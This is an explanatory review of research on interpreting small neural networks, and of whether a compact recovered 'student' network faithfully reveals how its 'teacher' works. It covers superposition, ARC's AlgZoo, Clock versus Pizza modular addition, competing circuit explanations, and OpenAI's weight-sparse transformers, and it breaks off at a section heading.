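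These networks were tiny: the one in the example worksheet has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, for a total of 25 weights and biases (the paper's text mentions only one hidden layer). In that example, the inputs change from −85 and −17 to −89 and −17. The two second-layer neurons that affect the output had weighted sums of about −221 and −85, so such a small change can't switch them on, and the output stays the same. Seeing this takes hardly any arithmetic, but it requires some idea of how a ReLU works, which few of the participants are likely to have had. An interpretability researcher would presumably do better. But some people spent more than 30 minutes on a single network, so even a patient expert could not work through much larger networks by hand.

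People can find a smaller model easier to predict than a larger one even when both give the same outputs. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. One version used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight. Both gave the same rounded prices for nearly all the apartments. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions.

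In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. Their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than that of the other groups, judging from the reported test statistics. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst, behind even those who saw no formula. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave the same pattern. Neural networks usually have far more than eight coefficients.

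The benefit of a shorter formula may not extend to other tasks. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features in an explanation affected how well people could identify the more accurate model.

None of these experiments used a network recovered from a black box. Craven and Shavlik built decision trees by querying trained networks, but they did not test the trees on readers. The results with people therefore show only how hard small models are to read in general, and a recovered network could be harder to read if its weights are less tidy.

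### Why the smallest network can be the hardest to read

A network with fewer neurons has fewer parts to inspect, but each neuron may help represent several features of the input. Researchers call this superposition. It can occur when a network has to represent more features than it has neurons and stores each feature as a pattern across several neurons.

Suppose that a network has to copy five features to five outputs, that each feature is either 0 or 1, and that only one is present at a time. Two hidden neurons are enough if the weights from each feature point in a different direction, 72° apart:

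| Feature | Weight into neuron A | Weight into neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The hidden neurons here have no activation function, so they pass on their weighted sums unchanged. To recover a feature, the network multiplies the values of A and B by that feature's two weights, adds the products to get s, and outputs ReLU(1.5s − 0.5). The output is 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the other four.

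Neither neuron can be interpreted by itself. A value of −0.81 in neuron A could indicate feature 3 or feature 4, and only neuron B distinguishes them. A network with five hidden neurons, one for each feature, performs the same task and is easy to read. It has 10 nonzero weights, compared with 18 in the two-neuron network. A penalty on nonzero weights therefore selects the more readable network, while a penalty on the number of neurons selects the two-neuron one. OpenAI's sparse language models have many neurons and few connections for the same reason.

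The compact two-neuron network also fails unexpectedly when features 1 and 3 occur together. The five-neuron network outputs both, but the two-neuron network outputs neither and instead outputs feature 2, which is absent, at a strength of 0.43. Queries with one feature at a time would never reveal this failure.

The number of nonzero weights is still only a rough guide to readability. In one experiment, researchers pruned a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 32 neurons to 539 weights, 2% of the original number, which left it with an accuracy of 90.5%. They then drew a diagram of every step of its arithmetic, but it had 963 nodes and 1,173 connections, and they could learn little from it. Next they left the first layer whole and pruned only the later ones. This network had an accuracy of 93.5% and was easier to follow, even though it kept 95% of its weights. Each first-layer neuron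 takes the pixels as input, so its hundreds of weights can be shown as a picture of what it responds to, and the few connections left in the later layers fit into one small diagram per digit.

The diagrams showed how the network reaches its answers. Its output for the digit 2 never changes, so it answers 2 only when the outputs for all the other digits are low enough. It rules out 0 when there is ink in the middle of the image.

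A reader of these diagrams noticed that the network seems to tell a 7 from a 1 by how close the digit's foot is to the bottom edge. MNIST images are positioned so that each digit's centre of mass is in the middle, and a 7 has most of its ink near the top, so its foot ends up lower than a 1's. This observation could help predict failures. If someone centred the digits by their outlines instead, the network would probably confuse more of them, although the shapes would look the same to a person.

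The researchers also drew a diagram of a pruned network that had learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, a standard exercise called CartPole. The network did not use the cart's velocity and still got the maximum score. The diagrams were much less useful for a convolutional network, because each filter weight appears once for every patch of the image. Even after pruning had reduced this network's accuracy to 80%, the diagram for one of its ten outputs had 1,659 nodes.

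### Small recurrent networks read as logic

The best evidence for readability comes from networks designed to be read. *Growing Sparse Computational Graphs with RNNs* describes "Bonsai Networks", small recurrent networks trained on simple logic problems and then pruned, usually by more than 90%. The developer wrote a Python function for each problem and used it to generate unlimited examples, so the function served as the teacher.

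Two design choices made the results easier to read. A special activation function lets a single neuron compute a logical operation such as "a and b" or "not a, and either b or not c". The weight penalty is close to an L0 penalty. It rises steeply near a weight of 0.1 and then stays almost level. An L1 penalty had worked poorly, perhaps because these logical neurons need fairly large weights.

One network learned to repeat the sequence −1, −1, 1. The developer expected it to use three memory cells, one for each position, but it needed only two:

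| Step | First cell | Second cell | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | −1 |
| 2 | False | False | −1 |
| 3 | True | True | 1 |

The output is the second cell's value, with true as 1 and false as −1. At each step, the first cell becomes true if the two cells matched, and the second becomes the opposite of the first cell's previous value. After step 3, the cells return to their starting values. A person can check the whole network in a minute, and the rule holds for sequences of any length.

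The explanations were less complete for slightly harder problems. A network that checks whether brackets balance has a counter that moves by 0.04 with each bracket, and a second cell that switches sign at every step. The developer wasn't sure why the network needed the second cell. The counter works only while it stays in the straight part of the activation function, so deep enough nesting should break the network. This prediction comes from reading the weights. Training used only limited nesting, and the developer doesn't report testing the prediction.

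The largest network applies one of four logical operations to two inputs, and a third input signals when to switch to the next operation. The developer worked out how the network stores the current operation, but not how it computes the answer. The half that computes the answer includes two neurons with six inputs each. An attempt to train a network to imitate a miniature computer processor failed, so there was no network to interpret.

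### Turning a network into a program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, describe an automated method that tries to turn a recurrent network into a short Python program that does the same thing. They tested it on 62 tasks that turn one or two lists of numbers into another list, such as adding binary numbers or finding the largest number so far. For each task, they searched for the smallest network with perfect accuracy on the test data.

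The size of the smallest network was sometimes informative. For example, the smallest network that could output the number from k steps earlier had k + 1 hidden values, enough to store the current number and the k before it. But the weights of these minimal networks usually looked random. If a network updates its hidden values with a linear formula, you can replace two of them with their sum and difference, adjust the weights to compensate, and get the same outputs. Any other reversible mixture works too, and the one that training finds depends on its random start.

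The method therefore begins by looking for the mixture in which the hidden values affect each other as little as possible, and it rounds weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number. These steps help most clearly with a network that adds up the last five numbers. Without them, the extracted program has five variables that start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0. One of its steps replaces a with −b + c + 190, and its output is 483 − d. With them, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them. Both programs are correct and have five variables, but a reader can understand what the network does only from the second.

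After the tidying, the method has to turn the network's continuous hidden values into whole numbers or bits. Suppose a hidden value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7. The gaps between these are all multiples of 1.5, so the values can be written as 1.5k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5, and the program only has to keep track of k. For binary addition, 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which the method read as two bits. It then searched for the shortest formulas that describe how the bits change:

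- The output digit is 1 if an odd number of the two input digits and the carry are 1.
- The new carry is 1 if at least two of them are 1.

This is the usual way of adding binary numbers by hand. Michaud and colleagues used a program verifier to prove that the extracted code is correct for binary numbers of any length. The proof rules out failures on new inputs for the program, but not for the original network, whose hidden values could drift away from the clusters on longer inputs.

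The method produced a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the small networks for the other 30 tasks also made no mistakes on the test data. The method failed on tasks such as finding the largest number so far and deciding whether a number is even. In some networks, the hidden values were too noisy to convert reliably, so the table of states contained a few wrong entries and no simple formula fitted it. Others stored information in a continuous quantity, for example to track which number had appeared most often.

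The method requires access to a network's hidden values, but someone who can only query the teacher can apply it to the student. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 of the tasks without a student by guessing a program from examples. The method solved only 19 of those 30.

Sometimes there is no short algorithm to find. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* examines a small transformer that reads two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and answers 0 or 1. It answers 98.6% of the 12,769 possible pairs correctly, and its answers form a black-and-white image. The analysis found that the transformer had memorized the shapes in this image and used no equation. A correct description of such a network must describe the shapes, even if a simple equation generated the training data. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* proposes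 a readable algorithm for a network from the same series of challenges, but its author had not checked the proposal with separate analyses and was not certain it was right.

### Accounting for every mistake

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, applies a much stricter standard. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

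The task that ARC has studied most is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. A recurrent ReLU network reads the numbers one by one and then outputs a logit for each position. For a list of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, ARC built a perfect network by hand with two hidden neurons:

1. After reading x₀, the neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀).
2. After reading x₁, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁).
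3. The logit for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, and the logit for the second position is the reverse.

For the list 3, 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0, then 2 and 0. The logits are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. A trained network of the same size, with ten weights, works nearly the same way but gets about one list in 13,000 wrong.

For most people, the three steps above would count as understanding the trained network too. ARC also wants to explain the network's accuracy from its weights instead of from test runs. The difference between the network's two logits has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with different values of a₀ and a₁ in each of six regions of the input plane. In four regions, checking which of a₀ and a₁ is larger proves that every answer is right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so mistakes can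 occur only in a thin wedge where x₀ and x₁ are almost equal. The size of the wedge gives the error rate of one in 13,000.

ARC then measures, in bits, how much of the explanation rests on coincidence. Checking whether a weight is positive or negative adds 1 bit, because it could have gone either way. Finding that two numbers agree to one part in 2,048 adds 11 bits, because the chance of such a close match is about 1 in 2¹¹. The explanation needs 14 checks of the signs and sizes of weights, four comparisons and two close matches, for a total of 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits. An explanation counts as full understanding if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. Training probably had to produce the two close matches to reach such a low error rate, so ARC considers it plausible that the 40 bits match the amount of optimisation.

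This rules out explanations that only list everything a network does. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so a region-by-region check of a deeper network would soon take more bits than its weights.

| Numbers in the list | Hidden neurons | Weights | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Full |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

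In the network with 432 weights, ARC identified what five of the 16 neurons do. One approximately holds the largest number up to the step before last, or 0 if all those numbers are negative. Another holds the amount by which the next number raised that maximum. A third holds the largest number so far minus the latest number, and the other two hold the same difference with one recent number left out of the maximum. These "leave-one-out" maximums are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

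ARC used this idea to build a 99% accurate network by hand, but it uses 22 hidden neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to any of them. The other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and small errors in the approximate descriptions add up. ARC therefore knows a good algorithm for the task and part of what the trained network does, but can't derive the network's 95.3% accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by testing it on random lists. ARC would consider doing so a major research breakthrough.

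Readers attempted the challenge in replies to *AlgZoo*. One found that four neurons hold mixtures of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, in proportions that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. This formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in those neurons. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this behaviour, and had not worked out how the network tracks positions.

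Another reader found that the network's hidden state moves along a spiral as it reads the list, and that the angle records the position. Removing almost any neuron badly damaged the accuracy, as one would expect of a compact network. This reader later wrote out formulas for the final hidden state that become linear once we know which neurons are on. When someone asked whether this could give an estimate of the accuracy, the reader said it was getting close, but the replies do not include an estimate.

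How hard a network is to understand depends on more than its size. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method for calculating the average output of a network with random weights without running it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons (about 328,000 weights), the method was sometimes as accurate as test runs that used a hundred times as much computation. It could also estimate the probability of outputs so rare that the test runs would probably have missed them. Random weights are easier to analyze because their effects largely follow simple statistics. Training creates specific patterns that matter more than those statistics suggest, and ARC has not yet extended the method to trained networks. A recovered network with a few hundred weights is therefore harder to analyze this way than a random network a thousand times its size.

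ARC's standard is far stricter than most users of a small copy would need. Someone who wants to know roughly how a teacher ranks numbers could be satisfied with the running maximum. But the unexplained part matters most to anyone worried about rare failures, because those failures could come from it.

### Noticing when a model is wrong

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether a readable model helps people catch its mistakes, using a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Their linear model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. Participants saw the prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

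People who could see the coefficients corrected the price less than those who saw only the prediction. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second, again judging from the test statistics. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In a fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients were again worse at correcting the model, by about 0.35 standard deviations. With it, they did not differ significantly from people who had not seen the coefficients.

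Other experiments have studied people debugging a model, which is closer to studying a recovered network. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) keeps a deep network's learned features and fits a sparse linear model on top of them, so that each decision depends on only a few features. The paper reports that this makes networks easier to debug. Its human experiments covered predicting the model's output, spotting misleading correlations it had learned, and checking explanations of its errors. Only the linear model is sparse, however, and the deep network that produces the features is not simplified.

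The apartment study contains a small example of successful debugging. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues wanted a case that the model would get badly wrong, so they read its coefficients, saw that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and made up an apartment with three bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. The participants saw the same formula, but they were trying to price apartments, not to find the model's weak points.

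## Whether the recovered network shows how the original works

A person who can read a small student network knows how the student works, but not necessarily how the teacher does. A simple argument suggests that a copy can't be both simpler than the teacher and faithful to it.

Suppose the student matches the teacher's outputs exactly. If the teacher is already as small as possible and its outputs determine its weights, the smallest student has the same weights, apart from symmetries that don't change the outputs, so it is no easier to understand than the teacher. If the teacher is larger than necessary, a smaller student exists, but it may compute the same outputs by different steps and so misrepresent how the teacher works.

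### Removing copies and keeping the rest

Exact recovery can produce a network that is no easier to read than the original. When Beiser and colleagues recovered a digit classifier with 512 hidden neurons, the copy also had 512, so there were no duplicates to remove.

But a smaller student can work the same way as its teacher. The teacher may be larger than necessary just because it has redundant neurons, such as duplicates or pairs that cancel. By Sussmann's theorem, this is the only way a tanh network with one hidden layer can be larger than necessary, so each neuron in the smallest exact student has the input weights and bias of at least one teacher neuron, up to sign.

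Even so, the student's neurons correspond to groups of teacher neurons. The five-neuron tanh network from earlier, which begins 2tanh(x) + 3tanh(−x), shrinks to the one-neuron network −tanh(x) + 3.81. Deleting the student's only neuron leaves an output of 3.81 for every input. Deleting the teacher's first neuron leaves −3tanh(x) + 3.81, because the second neuron remains. An experimenter has to delete both to get the student's result, and so has to know which teacher neurons form a group.

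Nobody knows how often trained networks are like this. Casper and colleagues found that many neurons can be merged with little effect, which suggests that approximate duplicates are common, but merging them loses some fidelity. The guarantee also fails for other designs. With a direct connection from input to output, a student can compute |x| with one neuron even if the teacher uses two. Some deep ReLU networks have weights that can vary without changing the function, even though no narrower network computes the same function.

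A search for a sparse student can also return a network with more neurons than the teacher. Suppose the teacher is the two-neuron network that stores five features, and each query contains only one feature. A penalty on nonzero weights then favours the five-neuron network, which is easy to read and matches the teacher on every query. But the five-neuron network doesn't show that the teacher outputs feature 2 when only features 1 and 3 are present.

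### Two ways to add numbers on a clock

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. They concluded that networks with perfect accuracy can use different algorithms.

Many of these networks place the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. Adding the angles requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points, which a transformer's attention can do.

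The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two points instead. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the circle. All pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. Finding the line requires only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. Opposite numbers are a problem because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers but the same midpoint. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another.

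For inputs a and b, each circle adds the following amount to the logit for a candidate answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w = 2πk/59, where k is a whole number called the frequency. It sets the order of the numbers around the circle. The second cosine in the Pizza formula is the Clock formula, which is largest when c is the right answer. The extra factor makes all the logits smaller when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle.

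Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention was constant and so could not multiply. In the constant-attention network, they removed everything but one circle at a time from the representation of the numbers. The Pizza formula then accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the logits, and the Clock formula for about 75%. As they varied the strength of attention between the two designs, networks switched fairly sharply from one algorithm to the other. Only 34% of the one-layer networks used circles. The rest used lines and more complicated curves, which the team left for future study.

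These networks give the same answers but different logits, so recording the logits is enough to tell them apart. The result therefore shows how little one can learn about a network's mechanism from its labels alone. It is weaker evidence about students that match every logit.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms. They grouped the neurons that use the same frequency and examined the shape that each group's weighted sums form across all pairs of inputs. In two networks that Zhong's team released, one of each type, the shape was the same flat disc, which is what midpoints produce. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the inputs that activated neurons most were also nearly the same for the two designs. They conclude that Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.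 *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one abstract algorithm in both types, despite differences in detail.

In the new measurements, the two designs still differed strongly overall on one measure that Zhong's team introduced, which is how similarly the logits respond to small changes in the two inputs. The measure could not classify every network, however. Whether two networks work the same way thus depends partly on how much detail the comparison includes. A student that adds numbers on circles could be right about the teacher's general method but wrong about which input pairs give the teacher its weakest logits.

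### The same picture from different parts

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw the same picture. The teacher networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Each picture is the output of a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Because position is the only input, the picture shows the network's whole behaviour, and each hidden neuron's activation can be drawn as a picture too.

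One teacher network produces an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the teacher as an ordinary layered network without changing its computation, then made a student by replacing the weights with random ones and training it on the colours of all 65,536 pixels. After 100,000 steps, the student's skull looked identical to the teacher's.

The student's hidden neurons look completely different from the teacher's. In the teacher, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The student's neurons show irregular patches, and its picture becomes symmetric only in the output layer. Changing a single weight in the teacher can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while such changes in the student distort the whole picture. The team selected which weights to show in the paper but published the results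 for all of them. Pictures of a butterfly and an apple gave similar results, as did students made only of ReLU neurons.

This experiment is close to black-box recovery, since the student learned only from the teacher's outputs. But nothing in the training rewarded a small or sparse student. The team also tried to train the teacher's original, sparser wiring from random weights, and all three attempts got stuck. The experiment shows that ordinary training can miss a tidy solution that the network can represent, but not what training with a sparsity penalty would have found.

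The Picbreeder teachers are also unusual because people selected their ancestors for regular patterns long before the skull appeared. Most teachers are trained by gradient descent and may resemble the disorganised student. If that student were the teacher, a search for a readable copy might well return the Picbreeder network. This copy would match every pixel and be easy to understand, but it would not show how the teacher draws the skull.

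### Counting the explanations of one network

Looking inside a network may not settle how it works either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR has several descriptions in simpler logical operations, including these two:

- At least one input is 1, and they are not both 1.
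- The first is 1 and the second is not, or the second is 1 and the first is not.

The researchers searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they listed every circuit that still computed XOR perfectly after they deleted the rest of the network, then listed the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical operations. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 readings each.

In the second search, they started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could carry out each step. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with their activations on a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm implied. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The two searches together gave 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

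Wider networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Choosing the sparsest explanation still left more than one. A larger network that distinguished images of 0 from images of 1 had the same problem, with 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

Small students are easier to explain because fewer explanations fit them. But even a single clear explanation of the student would not establish how the teacher works. The number of explanations found also depends on lenient rules. A circuit counts in the first search if it works by itself, even if the deleted neurons normally contribute to the output.

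### Fitting the outputs and predicting interventions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a tiny network to show how such rules can go wrong. Two neurons, A and B, each copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. A description that uses A alone, B alone, or both fits the outputs perfectly. Preferring the smallest description leaves a tie between A alone and B alone, and excludes the correct description, which uses both.

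Intervening on the neurons resolves the question. If X is 0 and the experimenter forces A to 1, the network outputs 1. The description with only B implies an output of 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B to 1 rules out the description with only A in the same way, leaving only the description with both.

A student with one neuron matches this teacher on every input, so no query can distinguish them. A black-box search that penalizes size can therefore select the wrong mechanism, however many queries the experimenter makes.

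*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* generalises the point by treating every explanation as a simplified model that has to answer certain questions about a network. A researcher chooses the questions, the kinds of explanation allowed and the measure of error. The score of an explanation e is

L(e) = the average, over all the questions, of the error in e's answers

The explanation is identifiable if, apart from harmless symmetries, only one allowed explanation has the lowest score. In black-box recovery, the allowed explanations are small networks, and every question has the form "what does the teacher output for this input?" When some explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can reduce the number that do but can't increase it. If too many explanations fit, it helps to restrict which are allowed, for example to sparse networks. But this restriction can't distinguish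 A from B in the example, where the remedy is to ask about interventions.

The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard statistics of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond. Interpretability methods can similarly find plausible explanations in networks with random weights, so the paper recommends a test against chance:

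1. Apply the method to the trained network and score the explanation it produces.
2. Apply the same method to B copies of the network with randomised weights.
3. Count the copies, m, whose explanations score at least as well, and compute p = (1 + m)/(B + 1).

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper applies the test to the language model BERT, using simple classifiers that predict from its activations whether a film review is positive. These did better than chance at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 randomised copies.

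The paper also recommends that researchers report how uncertain an explanation is and, if several fit equally well, report them all. For recovered networks, an experimenter could train many students from different random starts and describe each mechanism that appears. The experimenter could also recover students from randomised teachers to test whether the method finds convincing mechanisms that training did not produce. Neither step would reveal the second pathway in the example with A and B, because every smallest student would still have only one pathway.

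### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining one model with another. An explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time misdescribes it the other 10%, and a user may not know which cases those are. If the second model always agreed with the first, people could use it instead. Even where the two agree, they may rely on different information, as when a student network uses only one of two identical pixels. Rudin recommends training a readable model from the start for decisions in areas such as medicine and criminal justice.

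An exact, readable student largely answers this objection, because people can use it instead of the teacher and then don't need to know how the teacher worked. The objection is much more serious for the approximate copies that most searches produce, and for anyone who has to keep using the teacher or wants to study it.

One reply is that an explanation may only have to be useful for prediction or control, even if many others also fit. Méloux and colleagues describe this pragmatic view. Modular addition with 59 numbers has 3,481 possible pairs of inputs, so an experimenter can check them all. If a Clock student gives the right answer for each pair, it also predicts every answer of an accurate Pizza teacher, but it could still mislead someone who wanted to prune or edit the teacher. On larger problems, nobody can check every input, and agreement on familiar inputs may not extend to new ones.

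Another reply is that a recovered network can supply a hypothesis about how the teacher works. The hypothesis doesn't have to be right, provided the experimenter can look inside the teacher and test it.

### Testing a hypothesis on the teacher

Suppose the teacher is Zhong's constant-attention network, whose three main circles have frequencies 3, 17 and 44. A search has returned a student that matches the teacher's answer on all 3,481 pairs and appears to use Clock with those three frequencies. The hypothesis is that the teacher also uses Clock with them.

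If the student used the same frequencies as the teacher, that would be some evidence that it works the same way. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) found that networks trained from different random starts relied on different sets of three or four frequencies. With 59 numbers there are 29 distinct frequencies and 3,654 ways to choose three, so a student trained only on labels would be unlikely to pick the teacher's by chance. A student trained on logits has more information about the teacher's frequencies, because the teacher's logits rise and fall at those frequencies.

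The experimenter can then test whether the teacher depends on these frequencies:

1. Remove every other frequency from the teacher's representation of the numbers. If the hypothesis is right, accuracy should stay high.
2. Remove the three frequencies and keep the rest. Accuracy should fall to about 1.7%, the rate for guessing, or lower.
3. Repeat both steps with three frequencies chosen at random. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses a control of this kind, averaged over 20 random draws for each network.

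In *Progress measures*, removing the important frequencies made accuracy worse than chance, and removing all the others improved it. The division was less clear in Zhong's constant-attention network. With only the three main circles, its accuracy stayed above 90%, but its three weaker circles had an accuracy of 16.7% by themselves. These weaker circles help with pairs that are nearly opposite on the main ones. The student's three frequencies therefore account for most of the teacher's performance but omit the weaker circles.

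An experimenter can distinguish Clock from Pizza by keeping one circle and comparing pairs with the same sum. The table gives the correct answer's logit under each formula when only frequency 17 is kept.

| Pair | Sum | Difference | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 21 and 19 | 40 | 2 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 33 and 7 | 40 | 26 | 1 | 0.03 |

When Zhong and colleagues isolated circles in this way, the correct logits depended strongly on the difference between the inputs, and accuracy fell to zero at certain differences. The Clock hypothesis is therefore wrong for this teacher, even though the student gives the right answers and uses the right frequencies.

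A failed test like this one is more informative than a passed one because it rules out a hypothesis, whereas the XOR network passed every intervention for two different algorithms. An experimenter who can only query the teacher can't remove circles, but can still compare the logits for input pairs with the same sum. In the constant-attention network, the correct logit clearly depended on the difference between the two inputs even with all the circles in place, so queries alone are enough to cast doubt on Clock.

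## Sparse replacements connected to the original's internals

Besides comparing outputs, an experimenter who can see inside the teacher can train a student to match the teacher's activations at every layer, swap activations between the two networks, or build the student out of the teacher's own weights. Each of these methods excludes some of the students that match the teacher's outputs but compute them through different steps.

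Access to the internals still doesn't guarantee recovery. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. They then trained two replacements for one layer, each with the correct number of units. The first, a transcoder, learned to predict the layer's output from its input, and its squared error was only about 1% of the output's size. But on average, a real neuron's output weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.709 (an angle of about 45°) with those of the closest transcoder unit. The second, a sparse autoencoder, learned only to reconstruct the layer's output from the output itself. Its average similarity was 0.465 (about 62°).

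### Training with almost every weight at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while keeping nearly all of their weights at zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, much as in iterative hard thresholding. They gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights, until about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also tried the learned gates of Louizos and colleagues on a toy language task, but the gates gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity.

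The models were made sparse to reduce superposition, in which each neuron serves several features. They learned from code rather than from a teacher network, so at this stage they were not copies of another model.

To measure how tangled the models were, Gao's team wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Another is to decide whether `.add` or `+=` should follow a variable, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string. For each task, the team searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it.

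The search works on nodes. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a channel through which a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Each node has an on-off mask, and a node that is off is fixed at its average activation over the training data. Training adjusts the masks to minimise the error on the task plus a penalty for each node that is on. An on-off switch has no useful slope, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead when calculating the gradient. The team usually looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, meaning the right continuation gets a typical probability of about 86%.

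Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting a task's circuit severely damaged the model's performance on that task. Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but the team had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

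### A circuit with nine connections

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. It relies on attention, in which each head computes a query for the current token (a word or short piece of text) and a key for every token so far. The head attends most to the tokens whose keys match the query best, and it copies their values to the current position. The circuit works like this:

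1. The code opens a string with either `("` or `('`, each of which is a single token.
2. In the first layer, one neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind. Another gives a positive signal for a double mark and a negative signal for a single one.
3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. The query is practically constant, so the head attends to the opening mark wherever it is.
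4. The head copies the second signal to the current position. A positive value raises the probability of `")` and a negative one raises that of `')`.

The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses nine of them. Some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data, but others also respond to unrelated things.

Gao's team chose three circuits because they looked simple, and interpreted each by hand in about a day. One circuit predicts whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

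Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the result also depends on the length of the list. One opening bracket among 10 tokens averages 0.1 and two average 0.2, but two among 40 tokens average only 0.05. The team therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and the full model did fail on them. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list also made the sparse model close a flat list twice. Someone reading the circuit could thus predict which new inputs the network would get wrong, which is one of the harder tests of understanding.

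The third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, is less clear. The team could describe its two main steps but could not reduce it to a few nodes that each have one meaning.

### Bridges to a dense model

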